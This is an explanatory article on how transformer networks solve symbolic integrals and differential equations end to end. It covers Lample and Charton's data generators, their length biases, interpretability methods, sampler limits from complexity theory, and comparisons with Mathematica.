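# How neural networks solve symbolic mathematics end-to-end: mechanisms, failures and checks

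## What an end-to-end solver is and what it means to interpret one

Symbolic mathematics works with formulas exactly instead of approximating their values. A symbolic integrator given x/√(x² + 1) returns √(x² + 1) plus any constant, whose derivative is x/√(x² + 1). A symbolic solver given the differential equation xy′ − y + x = 0, which relates an unknown function y of x to its derivative y′, returns y = x log(c/x), where c is a constant. Computer algebra systems have done this work since the late 1960s. These programs, which include Mathematica, Maple and SymPy, manipulate formulas by exact algorithms.

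In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, Lample and Charton (2019) trained a neural network on millions of problems paired with their solutions. They gave it no rules of calculus, and it wrote each solution directly. On test problems like those it was trained on, it solved more than Mathematica did.

An end-to-end solver is a neural network that maps a problem directly to its answer, without hand-written rules or written intermediate steps. Chatbots, by contrast, often write out a derivation first. Skipping the intermediate steps can lower accuracy. In *CALT*, Kera, Arakawa and Sato (2025) trained small networks to multiply polynomials whose coefficients are integers modulo 7. A network that wrote the final product directly was right 31.7% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one that wrote the partial products first.

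An end-to-end solver's method is encoded in millions of numerical weights that no person chose, so nobody can read it line by line as they could an exact algorithm. Interpreting the solver means recovering that method, or enough of it to be useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard: someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

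### Why integration is hard to program

Differentiation is mechanical. Each operator has its own rule, and the product and chain rules combine them. A program that applies these rules from the outermost operator inward always finishes, and it does so quickly even on very large formulas.

Integration has no such procedure. Students learn integration by parts and change of variable, but neither is guaranteed to work. Some functions, such as exp(x²) and log(log(x)), have antiderivatives but no elementary ones, meaning ones built from constants, x, arithmetic, roots, exponentials, logarithms, and trigonometric functions and their inverses. Joseph Liouville proved in the 1830s that such cases exist, and he worked out what form an elementary antiderivative must take if there is one. In the late 1960s Robert Risch used this work to develop a method that turns an integral into a problem in algebra.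 In principle, it decides whether an elementary antiderivative exists and constructs it if so. A complete description of the Risch algorithm takes more than 100 pages, and when Lample and Charton wrote their paper, no mathematical software implemented all of it.

Part of the skill nevertheless looks like pattern recognition, which neural networks are good at. Lample and Charton give the example of formulas of the form yy′/√(y² + 1), which integrate to √(y² + 1). With y = x, this gives the integral at the start of this section, and the pattern is easy to spot. With y = sin(x), it becomes sin(x)cos(x)/√(sin²(x) + 1), which takes a moment longer to recognize. When y is a formula of twenty symbols, few people would see the pattern.

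### From formula to sequence

A network of this type reads and writes sequences of tokens, each one symbol, such as an operator, a variable or a digit. Formulas are not naturally sequences. In 2 + 3 × (5 + 2), the brackets and the precedence of × over + determine the order of operations, which differs from the left-to-right order of the symbols.

An expression tree makes that structure explicit, with operators as inner nodes and numbers and variables as leaves. Here the root is +. Its left child is the leaf 2 and its right child is ×. Under × hang the leaf 3 and another +, and under that + hang 5 and 2. Writing each node before its children, from left to right, gives the prefix notation

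+ 2 × 3 + 5 2

which needs no brackets. A reader can rebuild the tree because every operator takes a known number of operands. The first + needs two. The token 2 supplies one, and × opens the other. The × needs two in turn: 3 is the first, and the last + opens the second, which 5 and 2 complete. Each tree has exactly one prefix sequence and each valid sequence exactly one tree.

Lample and Charton chose sequences because networks that work on trees directly were more complicated and much slower. In their encoding, each operator, function and variable has its own token, while an integer becomes a sign followed by its digits. The encoding contains no other mathematics. It represents 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 as different sequences without marking them as equal, and it allows x/0 as a valid tree.

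A drawback of prefix notation is that an operator can be far from its second operand, because the whole first operand comes between them. According to *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra* (Shafiq, England and Zaidi, 2026), Kubota and colleagues judged the notation a poor fit for transformers for this reason, and got better results from an older type of network that processes tokens one after another.

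Leaving out the signs of integers, and writing pow for powers, the opening integral looks like this to the network:

/ x sqrt + pow x 2 1 → sqrt + pow x 2 1

The answer is the problem with its first two tokens deleted, so a program that deletes two tokens would get it right, as would a person who integrates by substitution. The basic difficulty in interpreting a solver from its successes is that different methods can produce the same correct answer.

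### The network and how it writes an answer

*Int2Int* (Charton, 2025), the manual of a software package for such experiments, describes the approach as translating sentences that state problems into sentences that state solutions. The network is therefore a transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017 for translating between human languages. It has an encoder, which processes the problem, and a decoder, which writes the answer.

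Both halves represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which also carries information about the token's position. In Lample and Charton's model the vectors have 512 entries, and 6 layers update them in turn. Larger models did no better. A layer does two things. Its attention heads, 8 of them here, move information between positions. Each head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at every position: a query, a key and a value. Position t then gives position s a weight proportional to

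exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d)

where qₜ is the query at t, kₛ the key at s, and d the length of these vectors. The head scales the weights so that they sum to one, averages the values with them, and adds the result, after a further linear map, to the vector at t. In this way the position of an operator can collect information about its operands, however far away they stand. After attention comes a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

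Attention heads and MLPs add their output to the running vector rather than overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this additive structure as one reason transformers suit internal analysis, because a researcher can treat the vector at any layer as a sum of contributions and remove one of them.

The encoder runs once over the problem and leaves one vector for each input token. The decoder runs once for each token of the answer. Its heads attend to the tokens already written and to the encoder's vectors, and its final output is a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of an entire answer y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to a problem x is the product

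p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, to raise the probability of the reference answers. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, which contains no derivative or equation. A correct integral written differently from the reference answer counts as an error during training. The network acquires any calculus it learns as a means of predicting the next token of a reference answer.

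The simplest way to produce an answer is greedy decoding, which appends the most probable token, runs the decoder again, and stops when the decoder emits an end marker. This can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the decoder gives "/" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "sqrt" 0.4, but the best completion after "/" has probability 0.5 and the best after "sqrt" has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "/" and ends with an answer of probability at most 0.30, while the best answer starting with "sqrt" has probability 0.36.

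Beam search guards against this by keeping several partial answers at every step, extending all of them and retaining the best. Lample and Charton used widths of 1 (greedy decoding), 10 and 50. They divided each candidate's log-probability by its length, because the raw log-probability falls with every token and so favours short formulas. The procedure doesn't force outputs to be valid prefix sequences, but almost all of them were, and Lample and Charton counted the rest as wrong answers.

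Wide beams help most with differential equations, whose solutions can take many equivalent forms. For example, x log(c/x) and cx − x log(x) describe the same family. Lample and Charton counted a problem as solved if any candidate in the beam was correct, so a result at width 50 measures the network together with an external check that picks out the right candidate.

### Rule, computation, correctness

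Suppose a solver returns √(x² + 1) as the integral of x/√(x² + 1). One rule that might describe its behaviour is to return the denominator when the numerator is yy′ and the denominator is √(y² + 1). A cruder rule is to return any denominator that is a square root. Both rules fit every input of the form yy′/√(y² + 1), including this one. The input 1/√(x² + 1) distinguishes them, because its integral is the inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹(x), but the cruder rule still gives √(x² + 1). Testing which rule fits requires only well-chosen inputs and a record of the outputs.

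Barez and colleagues distinguish behavioural interpretability from mechanistic interpretability. Behavioural interpretability treats the network as a black box and studies its input-output pairs on a finite test set, while mechanistic interpretability examines its weights and its activations (the vectors it computes along the way). Two networks can agree on every test input but compute their answers in radically different ways, and one may use a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar problems. A rule that perfectly describes a network's outputs may therefore not describe the computation that produces them.

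The third question is whether the answer is right. For an integral, differentiating the output usually settles this without access to the network. Correctness is independent of the other two questions. Checking an answer doesn't show how the network found it, and the answer can still be wrong even when the mechanism is fully understood.

### Tools for looking inside

Attribution assigns each input token a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Most methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, or by rerunning the network with parts of the input masked. In the example above, a score near zero for the numerator would be evidence for the cruder rule, since that rule ignores the numerator. A high score would show that the numerator matters, but not what the network does with it. The scores are not always reliable. Barez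 and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and Sharkey and colleagues cite tests in which some gradient-based methods gave results that did not depend on the model.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict a property from the network's activations. For example, a researcher could label thousands of quotients by whether the numerator equals yy′ and test whether a probe can recover the label at a given layer. Mathematics is convenient for probing because software can compute many such labels exactly. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the network uses it, so Sharkey and colleagues would use probes only to generate hypotheses. Probes can also detect only the properties that researchers thought to label.

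Ablation neutralises part of a network, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over a dataset, to see what the network can no longer do. If integration fails without a certain attention head, the network needed that head, but maybe only for something as general as keeping track of where the formula ends. Other components also sometimes take over when one is ablated, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In one case they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that is central to a task can look minor under ablation.

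Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations on one input with those from another. If the output moves towards the other input's answer, the copied activations carry information that distinguishes the two inputs. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the procedure to non-specialists as three runs: one on a source input, one on a slightly different target input, and one on the target with an activation copied from the source. For an integrator, the source could be x/√(x² + 1) and the target 1/√(x² + 1). Their correct answers begin with different tokens, sqrt and sinh⁻¹. If copying the activation at the numerator's position in some layer switches the first output token from sinh⁻¹ to sqrt, that activation carries enough information to determine the choice between them.

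This is more selective than ablation, because everything the two inputs share stays the same. For the same reason, it cannot detect a component that treats both inputs alike, such as one that identifies the input as a quotient. Copying an activation from an input that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B. If a behaviour needs both, restoring either one alone does nothing, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either one is enough, restoring one restores the behaviour, while corrupting only one does not break it. Results from both tests hold only for the inputs tested. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that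 a different way of corrupting the input or measuring the effect could lead to a different interpretation. Those experiments used decoder-only language models, so it is unknown how much these choices matter in an encoder-decoder solver.

A circuit is a subset of the network's components, and the connections between them, that suffices for a given behaviour. To test one, researchers replace all activations outside it with those from another input and check that the behaviour survives. They also ablate the circuit and check that the behaviour degrades. Of these tools, a circuit comes closest to explaining a computation, but the explanation is usually partial. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues add that a circuit can approximate a network's average performance on a task well but its performance on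 any single example badly. Most methods for finding circuits also explain the choice of only one token, whereas an integral can be dozens of tokens long.

### The present state

Hardly anyone has used these tools on symbolic integration. For a survey published in November 2026, Shafiq and colleagues searched the literature from 2010 to 2025 and selected 76 studies of machine learning in computer algebra. Most use a learned model to guide exact software, for example by choosing the order in which an algorithm handles variables, so a bad choice slows the computation but doesn't make the answer wrong. Few studies replace the algorithm outright, and the survey names only two areas where any do, symbolic integration and the computation of Gröbner bases, a convenient standard form for systems of polynomial equations. For symbolic integration, it lists only one study that applied an explainability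 method, and the network in that study predicts whether an exact integration routine will work on a given problem rather than producing the integral itself.

The survey's search terms came from machine learning and computer algebra, not interpretability, so it may have missed work published under other headings, but the gap is still wide. Most of what researchers know about the internals of mathematical transformers comes from networks trained on other tasks, and researchers have not tested whether most of those findings also hold for an integrator.

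## How problems are generated together with their solutions

Lample and Charton trained their networks on tens of millions of solved problems, more than any existing collection contained. The rule-based integrator RUBI comes with about 72,000 integration problems. Maplesoft, which makes Maple, keeps a test suite of 47,745 examples, but Barket, England and Gerhard (2023) found in *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* that only 8,174 of them were elementary functions with elementary integrals.

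A program has to generate the training data. It can make up problems and then solve them, but then the data can only be as good as the solver. It can also produce each problem together with its answer, without solving anything. Kera and colleagues point out that this second approach often raises unexplored questions in computer algebra. Lample and Charton used both methods, and their choices determined which problems the network was trained on and, to a large extent, which ones it could solve.

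### Random formulas

Every generator here needs random formulas, which start as random expression trees. The simplest method grows the tree from the root and uses fixed probabilities to decide whether each node becomes a leaf, an operator with one operand or an operator with two. Lample and Charton rejected this method because it favours some shapes over others, such as deep trees over broad ones. They wanted every shape with a given number of operators to be equally likely.

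That takes some counting. Suppose a half-built tree has s empty slots and k operators still to place, and let W(s, k) be the number of ways to finish it. The first slot can become a leaf, an operator with one operand (which opens one new slot) or an operator with two (which opens two). So

W(s, k) = W(s − 1, k) + W(s, k − 1) + W(s + 1, k − 1),

with W(s, 0) = 1, and W(0, k) = 0 when k > 0. Choosing among the three options in proportion to the three terms makes all shapes equally likely. For a tree with two operators, which starts from one empty slot, W(1, 2) = 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. The root should therefore take one operand in a third of cases and two operands in the rest. A fair coin at the root would make each of the two shapes with a one-operand root twice as likely as each of the other four.

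The program then fills in the symbols. Lample and Charton allowed up to 15 operators, drawn from the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions of one argument (exp, log, the square root, and the trigonometric and hyperbolic functions with their inverses). The leaves were x and the non-zero integers from −5 to 5, which makes 11. If Eₙ is the number of expressions with n operators, then E₀ = 11 and

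Eₙ = 15Eₙ₋₁ + 4(E₀Eₙ₋₁ + E₁Eₙ₋₂ + … + Eₙ₋₁E₀),

because the root is either one of the 15 functions applied to a smaller expression or one of the four operations joining two smaller ones. There are 649 expressions with one operator and 66,847 with two. For 15, Lample and Charton put the number at about 10³⁴. They argue that a network trained on some 40 million examples cannot have memorized a space of that size, although *Can Neural Networks Learn Symbolic Rewriting?* (2019) found that many of their test problems match a training problem except for constants and signs.

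### Making pairs for integration

In forward generation, the program draws a random function and passes it to SymPy. If SymPy returns an integral, the program keeps the pair, and otherwise it discards the function. For example, the integral of cos⁻¹(x) is x cos⁻¹(x) − √(1 − x²), so a 2-token problem has an 11-token solution. The method is slow, partly because most long random functions have no elementary integral and the program has to try many to find one that does. It is also limited to problems that SymPy can solve. SymPy could integrate only 30% of the test problems that Lample and Charton made by the backward method.

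Backward generation reverses the order. The program draws a random function, differentiates it, and stores the derivative as the problem and the function as the answer. Drawing x tan(eˣ/x), for instance, yields the integrand

[x tan(eˣ/x) + (x − 1)eˣ/cos²(eˣ/x)] / x.

Differentiation always succeeds and takes almost no time, so the program needs no integrator at all. But it also lengthens formulas, here from 7 tokens to 24. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, a review of Lample and Charton's paper, gives the example of sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))). Its derivative is

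cos(sin(sin(sin(x)))) · cos(sin(sin(x))) · cos(sin(x)) · cos(x).

Each additional layer of nesting adds a factor to the derivative that is longer than any of the others, so the derivative's length grows roughly with the square of the function's length.

The backward method also misses some easy problems. The integral of x³ sin(x) is −x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x), which contains 15 operators, and a random draw is very unlikely to produce exactly that. Lample and Charton's remedy was integration by parts. The program draws two functions F and G, computes their derivatives f and g, and uses the identity

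∫Fg = FG − ∫fG.

If the dataset already contains the integral of fG, the identity gives the integral of Fg, and vice versa. If it contains neither, the program draws new functions.

If F = x and G = sin(x), then fG is sin(x), whose integral is −cos(x), so the integral of x cos(x) is x sin(x) + cos(x). Once this result is in the dataset, F = x² and G = −cos(x) give the integral of x² sin(x) as −x² cos(x) + 2x sin(x) + 2 cos(x). Continuing in this way, the program can find the integrals of x³ sin(x) and even x¹⁰ sin(x) without calling an integrator.

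### Differential equations from their solutions

The solution of a first-order differential equation contains a free constant c. Lample and Charton start from such a solution and look for a differential equation that it satisfies for every value of c. To build the solution, they generate a random function of x and replace one leaf of its expression tree with c. The program can always isolate c because it occurs only once and every operator they use has an inverse. If c occurs twice, as in c log(x + c), isolating it may be impossible.

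Suppose the draw is y = x log(c/x). Dividing by x gives y/x = log(c/x), and exponentiating gives e^(y/x) = c/x. Hence

c = x e^(y/x).

The right-hand side, which Lample and Charton call F(x, y), has the same value all along a solution curve, so its derivative with respect to x is zero. Since y depends on x,

0 = e^(y/x) + x e^(y/x) (y′/x − y/x²) = e^(y/x) (1 + y′ − y/x).

The exponential is never zero, so the program can drop it. Multiplying what remains by x gives xy′ − y + x = 0, the equation that opened the previous section. In general, the method yields ∂F/∂x + y′ ∂F/∂y = 0. F is called a first integral because it stays constant along solutions. *FISolver* (2026) uses backward generation to train a system that finds first integrals.

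Second-order equations have two free constants, and the program removes them one at a time. From y = c₁eˣ + c₂e^(−x) it isolates

c₂ = eˣy − c₁e^(2x).

Differentiating gives 0 = eˣ(y′ + y) − 2c₁e^(2x), which the program solves for the other constant:

c₁ = ½ e^(−x)(y′ + y).

Differentiating again gives 0 = ½ e^(−x)(y″ − y), so y″ − y = 0. As before, the first step always works because c₂ occurs only once. But the program can isolate c₁ from the intermediate equation only about half the time, and Lample and Charton skipped the other cases.

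### Simplifying the data

Random formulas contain a lot of redundancy, so Lample and Charton simplified them before training. They replaced x + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 with x + 5, log(e^(x+3)) with x + 3, and cos²(x) + sin²(x) with 1. They did not simplify √((x − 1)²) to x − 1, because the two are equal only when x is at least 1. To catch invalid formulas such as log(0), they evaluated every part of a formula that did not depend on x and discarded the formula if any result was not a finite real number. They also removed expressions of more than 512 tokens.

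The program also uses free constants to shorten expressions further. In x + x tan(3) + cx + 1, the coefficient of x is 1 + tan(3) + c, which is an arbitrary constant, so the program shortens the expression to cx + 1. Some of these replacements are not strictly valid. For example, the program turns tan(√c₂ x) + cosh(c₁ + 1) + 4 into c₁ + tan(c₂x), although the constant term of the original can never be less than 5.

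Simplification makes training easier but removes a type of problem that users of computer algebra might pose. Davis's example is the integral of sin²(e^(e^x)) + cos²(e^(e^x)). The integrand looks complicated but equals 1, so the integral is x. Backward generation and integration by parts cannot produce such a problem, and forward generation would produce it only by luck. Davis suggests adding a program that rewrites simple expressions in complicated ways.

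### Length, and what happens when the generator changes

The generators leave a clear mark on the lengths of problems and solutions. Lample and Charton report these averages in tokens, with standard deviations:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Problem length | Solution length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 18.9 ± 6.9 | 49.6 ± 48.3 |
| Backward | 40 million | 70.2 ± 47.8 | 21.3 ± 8.3 |
| Integration by parts | 20 million | 17.5 ± 9.1 | 26.4 ± 11.3 |
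| First-order equations | 40 million | 123.6 ± 115.7 | 23.0 ± 15.2 |
| Second-order equations | 40 million | 149.1 ± 130.2 | 24.3 ± 14.9 |

Most problems in the forward and backward sets are not similar in length to their solutions. In samples of 10,000 pairs, Barket and colleagues found that the two lengths differed by fewer than 10 tokens in 29% of forward pairs and 9% of backward pairs, compared with 65% of pairs made by integration by parts.

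To see how much the data's source mattered, Lample and Charton trained four networks on different combinations of the integration data and tested each on problems from all three generators. The table gives the percentage solved at beam widths of 1, 10 and 50.

| Test problems | Beam width | Trained on forward | Trained on backward | Trained on backward + by parts | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
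| Forward | 1 | 93.6 | 18.9 | 41.6 | 89.1 |
| Forward | 10 | 95.6 | 24.6 | 54.9 | 93.4 |
| Forward | 50 | 96.2 | 27.5 | 56.1 | 94.3 |
| Backward | 1 | 10.9 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Backward | 10 | 13.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Backward | 50 | 17.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| By parts | 1 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 96.8 | 97.2 |
| By parts | 10 | 86.8 | 54.6 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| By parts | 50 | 88.9 | 59.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 |

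The forward-trained and backward-trained networks were each nearly perfect on their own kind of problem. The forward-trained network solved only 17.2% of backward problems, even with 50 attempts at each. The backward-trained network solved 27.5% of forward problems and failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Adding problems generated by integration by parts to the backward training data doubled accuracy on forward problems to 56.1%. Adding forward data as well raised it to 94.3%, about two points below the network trained on forward data alone.

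Lample and Charton attribute the failures to the lengths of problems and solutions. In backward data the solution is usually much shorter than the problem, so a network trained on it learns that integration shortens expressions. Forward problems don't follow that pattern. Both networks did better on integration-by-parts problems, where lengths change less, which fits this explanation. The forward-trained network did best on them, and its training problems were about as short.

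The datasets also differ in more than length. Davis points out that a differentiation program probably writes the factors of a chain-rule derivative in a fixed order, which a backward-trained network could come to rely on. Accuracy on whole test sets cannot separate the two explanations. A more direct test would compare a backward-trained network's accuracy on forward problems with short solutions to its accuracy on forward problems with long ones.

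The success of the mixture also doesn't show that the network can handle integrals in general, because all three tests use problems from generators in the mixture. Barket and colleagues question whether training on all the data removes the length patterns or only teaches the network each of them. Davis notes that the mixture contains no sums of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one, although the integral of such a sum is just the sum of the two answers.

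The constants in the training problems also matter. *Func-JEPA* (2026), which introduces a different learned integrator, reports a test of Lample and Charton's pretrained network on 300 integrands whose coefficients are often larger than the small integers in its training data. The network solved 68.7% of them, while SymPy solved 99.3%. It solved 90% of another 30 integrals chosen for their difficulty, so the coefficients are a more likely cause of its failures than the difficulty of the integration. Generators for other kinds of mathematics raise similar questions about the distribution of integers or matrices.

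### Generators built on the theory of integration

Barket, England and Gerhard set out to produce more varied data by running integration algorithms in reverse. They started from Liouville's theorem. If a function f has an elementary integral, the theorem gives its form:

∫f = v₀ + c₁ log(v₁) + … + cₘ log(vₘ),

where the c's are constants and the v's contain only the ingredients of f itself. Their generator of 2023, RISCH, uses the part of the Risch algorithm that tests whether a fraction has an integral of this form. The generator chooses the denominator first, leaves the numerators unknown, and works out which numerators pass the test.

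In one example, log(x) + 1 is a factor of the denominator, and the numerator above it, a(x), is unknown. The Risch algorithm uses both to compute a polynomial in a new variable z, and the fraction has an elementary integral exactly when every root of this polynomial is constant. Here the root is x·a(x). If a(x) = 1, the root is x, which is not constant, so 1/(log(x) + 1) has no elementary integral. If a(x) = C/x, the root is C, and the integral is C log(log(x) + 1). When the denominator has repeated factors, the generator can choose some numerators freely, including their length. In a sample of 10,000 problem-solution pairs, 86% had a problem and solution whose lengths were within 10 tokens of each other.

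RISCH is hard to extend, however. The 2023 version handled logarithms and exponentials but not roots, and the algebra became unwieldy when a factor of the denominator had degree three or more. Barket, England and Gerhard (2024) therefore returned to differentiation in *The Liouville Generator for Producing Integrable Expressions*, but chose the functions to differentiate more carefully. They took the structure of these functions from the Risch–Norman algorithm, a simpler relative of Risch's method that assumes an answer in Liouville's form and solves for its coefficients.

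An example shows what ordinary backward generation misses. The derivative of 1/log(x) + 1/log²(x) is

−1/(x log²(x)) − 2/(x log³(x)),

in which log(x) appears in the denominators only to the second and third power. To get a term with the first power, 1/(x log(x)), the solution has to contain log(log(x)) as well, and a random draw would rarely add it. The new generator, LIOUVILLE, takes factors of the solution's denominator and adds their logarithms on purpose. Here it adds log(log(x)), and the derivative becomes

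(log²(x) − log(x) − 2) / (x log³(x)).

Combining the terms over a common denominator also keeps the integrand short. The generator only has to differentiate, so it can handle deeper nesting and special functions, which have standard names but are not elementary. In a sample of 100,000 integrands, Barket and colleagues found no two that differed only in their coefficients. LIOUVILLE's problems are still longer than their solutions on average, but the gap is smaller than with backward generation. Like the earlier methods, LIOUVILLE would almost never produce Davis's example of a complicated expression that equals 1.

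Their remaining generator uses substitution. If the dataset contains cos(x) and its integral sin(x), then replacing x with x² in both and multiplying the first by 2x, the derivative of x², gives the new pair 2x cos(x²) and sin(x²). *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (Barket, England and Gerhard, 2025) uses a million training examples, drawn equally from all six generators. The networks trained on them predicted which of Maple's 13 integration methods would give the most compact answer, rather than writing the integrals themselves. The best network picked an optimal method almost 90% of the time on 70,000 new problems from the same generators, but only 73% of the time on 13,040 examples from Maple's test suite. So, at least for this task, even six generators did not reproduce the problems that Maple's users and developers had collected. The result does not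 show whether an end-to-end integrator would generalize better after training on the same mixture.

Shafiq and colleagues describe a similar approach to Gröbner bases, in which a program draws a random basis and then rewrites it as an ordinary-looking system of polynomials. As with integration, the resulting data is biased in the relative lengths of problems and answers.

### A limit on efficient generators

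These biases all come from particular generators, and a better one might avoid them. But in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) proved that for some decision problems (problems with yes-or-no answers), no fast generator can avoid bias altogether.

A decision problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and to coNP if every "no" answer has one. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. The theorem assumes that NP and coNP are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

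Yehuda and colleagues define a sampler as a randomized program that outputs inputs of a requested length with their correct labels, "yes" or "no". They call it complete if it can produce every sufficiently long input. They show that if NP and coNP differ, no polynomial-time sampler for an NP-hard problem is complete, and that the inputs such a sampler can produce form an easier problem, which is no longer NP-hard.

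The proof relies on the sampler's random bits. If the sampler outputs an input with the label "no", anyone who has the bits it used can rerun it and get the same input and label, so the bits prove the "no". Because the sampler is fast, it uses few bits and the check is also fast. The same is true of every "yes", so the problem of labelling the sampler's outputs lies in both NP and coNP. A complete sampler would therefore place the whole original problem in both classes, which is impossible for an NP-hard problem if NP and coNP differ.

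The easier problem may even be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues constructed an artificial NP-hard problem for which a classifier that reads only the first bit is almost always correct on inputs from any polynomial-time sampler.

They also trained a network on a more practical problem, judging whether the results of one database query always lie within those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of query pairs, and the researchers made 99 variants of each pair by rewriting it in ways that preserved the label. After 15 million examples, the network was 94.2% accurate on new pairs made in the same way. Its accuracy was lower on all 537,477,120 pairs of queries with two conditions each, and lower still on a balanced set of longer queries. As with the integrators, testing on problems from the same generator had overstated how well the network would do on others.

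Yehuda and colleagues cite Lample and Charton's work as an attempt on a hard problem with biased data, but their theorem does not apply to it directly. The theorem needs examples of both "yes" and "no". Lample and Charton's data contains only functions that have elementary integrals, and their network never has to recognize one that does not, so the theorem rules nothing out in this case. With no cap on size, backward generation could reach every function that has an elementary integral, because any elementary function could be drawn as the solution. It would not reach every way of writing that function, as Davis's disguised 1 shows, and it would reach some functions only with negligible probability. Backward data lacks x³ sin(x) because its integral is unlikely to be drawn, not because of a limit from complexity theory.

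The obstacle returns if a solver must also recognize when a function has no elementary integral, an answer that *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) includes among the correct outputs for this task. Davis, citing a 1969 paper by Daniel Richardson, notes that no program can decide in every case whether an elementary function has an elementary integral. The Risch algorithm can decide this question only where a program can tell whether an expression equals zero, which is also undecidable in general. No complete sampler can exist for an undecidable question, however slow, whether or not NP equals coNP. If one did, a program could settle any sufficiently long input by running the sampler on every possible string of random bits until that input appeared with its label.

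## What the networks' success rests on

With greedy decoding, which produces one answer per problem, Lample and Charton's networks solved 93.6 to 98.4% of new integrals from the same generators as their training data. They did worse on differential equations, solving 77.6% of first-order equations and 43.0% of second-order ones. Allowing ten candidates per problem raised these figures to 90.5% and 73.0%, and allowing 50 raised them to 94.0% and 81.2%.

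The networks may have learned to recognize the forms that derivatives take. But many test problems closely resemble training problems, and a program outside the network picks the right answer from up to 50 attempts. Each of these could explain part of the results, and their shares probably differ between integrals and differential equations.

### The comparison with commercial software

Lample and Charton ran Mathematica on 500 problems of each kind and gave it 30 seconds per problem. On the integrals they also ran Maple and Matlab, a numerical package with a symbolic toolbox. An answer that contained a special function or an unevaluated integral counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage solved.

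| Solver | Integrals | First-order equations | Second-order equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematica | 84.0 | 77.2 | 61.6 |
| Maple | 67.4 | – | – |
| Matlab | 65.2 | – | – |
| Network, 1 candidate | 98.4 | 81.2 | 40.8 |
| Network, 10 candidates | 99.6 | 94.0 | 73.2 |
| Network, 50 candidates | 99.6 | 97.0 | 81.0 |

The time limit made little difference to Mathematica's score on integrals. With three minutes per problem, it solved 84.6% and was still running on another 1.6%, so it could have solved at most 86.2% with unlimited time. The network usually needed less than a second.

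The choice of problems mattered more. SymPy had already solved every forward problem, so Lample and Charton left those out and took all 500 integrals from the backward generator, which produces long integrands with short answers. Davis calls this a niche that the makers of Mathematica had little reason to prioritize. He also objects that every test problem had an elementary solution, the only kind the network wrote, while Mathematica also searches for solutions with special functions. For differential equations, where special functions enlarge the search most, he calls the network's advantage "entirely unfair". He adds that the network almost certainly could not integrate 1/(x² + a²), because x was the only variable in its training integrals.

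The gap was much smaller on another test set, used in *Symbolic integration by integrating learning models with different strengths and weaknesses* (2021), where Mathematica solved 98.30% of the problems and a combination of eight networks solved 99.79%. In January 2020, Facebook AI announced Lample and Charton's work in *Using neural networks to solve advanced mathematics equations*, claiming more speed and accuracy than Maple, Mathematica and Matlab. The table supports that claim for backward integrals, but for second-order equations the network beat Mathematica only when it had several attempts.

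### Recognizing derivatives

One of the integrals that the network solved with greedy decoding, and that Mathematica and Matlab did not, was

(16x³ − 42x² + 2x) / √(−16x⁸ + 112x⁷ − 204x⁶ + 28x⁵ − x⁴ + 1).

Let u = 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x². Then the numerator is u′, and squaring u gives

u² = 16x⁸ − 112x⁷ + 204x⁶ − 28x⁵ + x⁴,

so the expression under the root is 1 − u². The integrand is therefore u′/√(1 − u²), the derivative of sin⁻¹(u), and the answer is sin⁻¹(4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²). When Lample and Charton wrote the denominator as √(1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)²), Mathematica found the answer too. Multiplying out the square had hidden the pattern.

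The network may have found the answer without recognizing the polynomial under the root as an expanded form of 1 − u². Integrating the numerator term by term gives u directly. The sign of the x⁸ term then shows whether to apply sin⁻¹, for a denominator of √(1 − u²), or sinh⁻¹, for √(1 + u²). A solver that recognized the general shape of the problem could thus get the right answer without checking the other coefficients and powers against each other. This shortcut would be safe in backward data, where a fraction of this shape is usually the derivative of sin⁻¹(u) or sinh⁻¹(u). One way to test for it would be to change 28x⁵ to 27x⁵, which almost certainly leaves a function with no elementary integral, and see whether the network still returns the same answer. Lample and Charton report no such test.

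A first-order equation that defeated Mathematica has the same pattern inside it:

3xy cos(x) − √(9x² sin²(x) + 1) y′ + 3y sin(x) = 0.

With v = 3x sin(x), the differential equation rearranges to y′/y = v′/√(v² + 1). Integrating both sides gives log(y) = sinh⁻¹(v) plus a constant, so y = c exp(sinh⁻¹(3x sin(x))), which is the network's answer.

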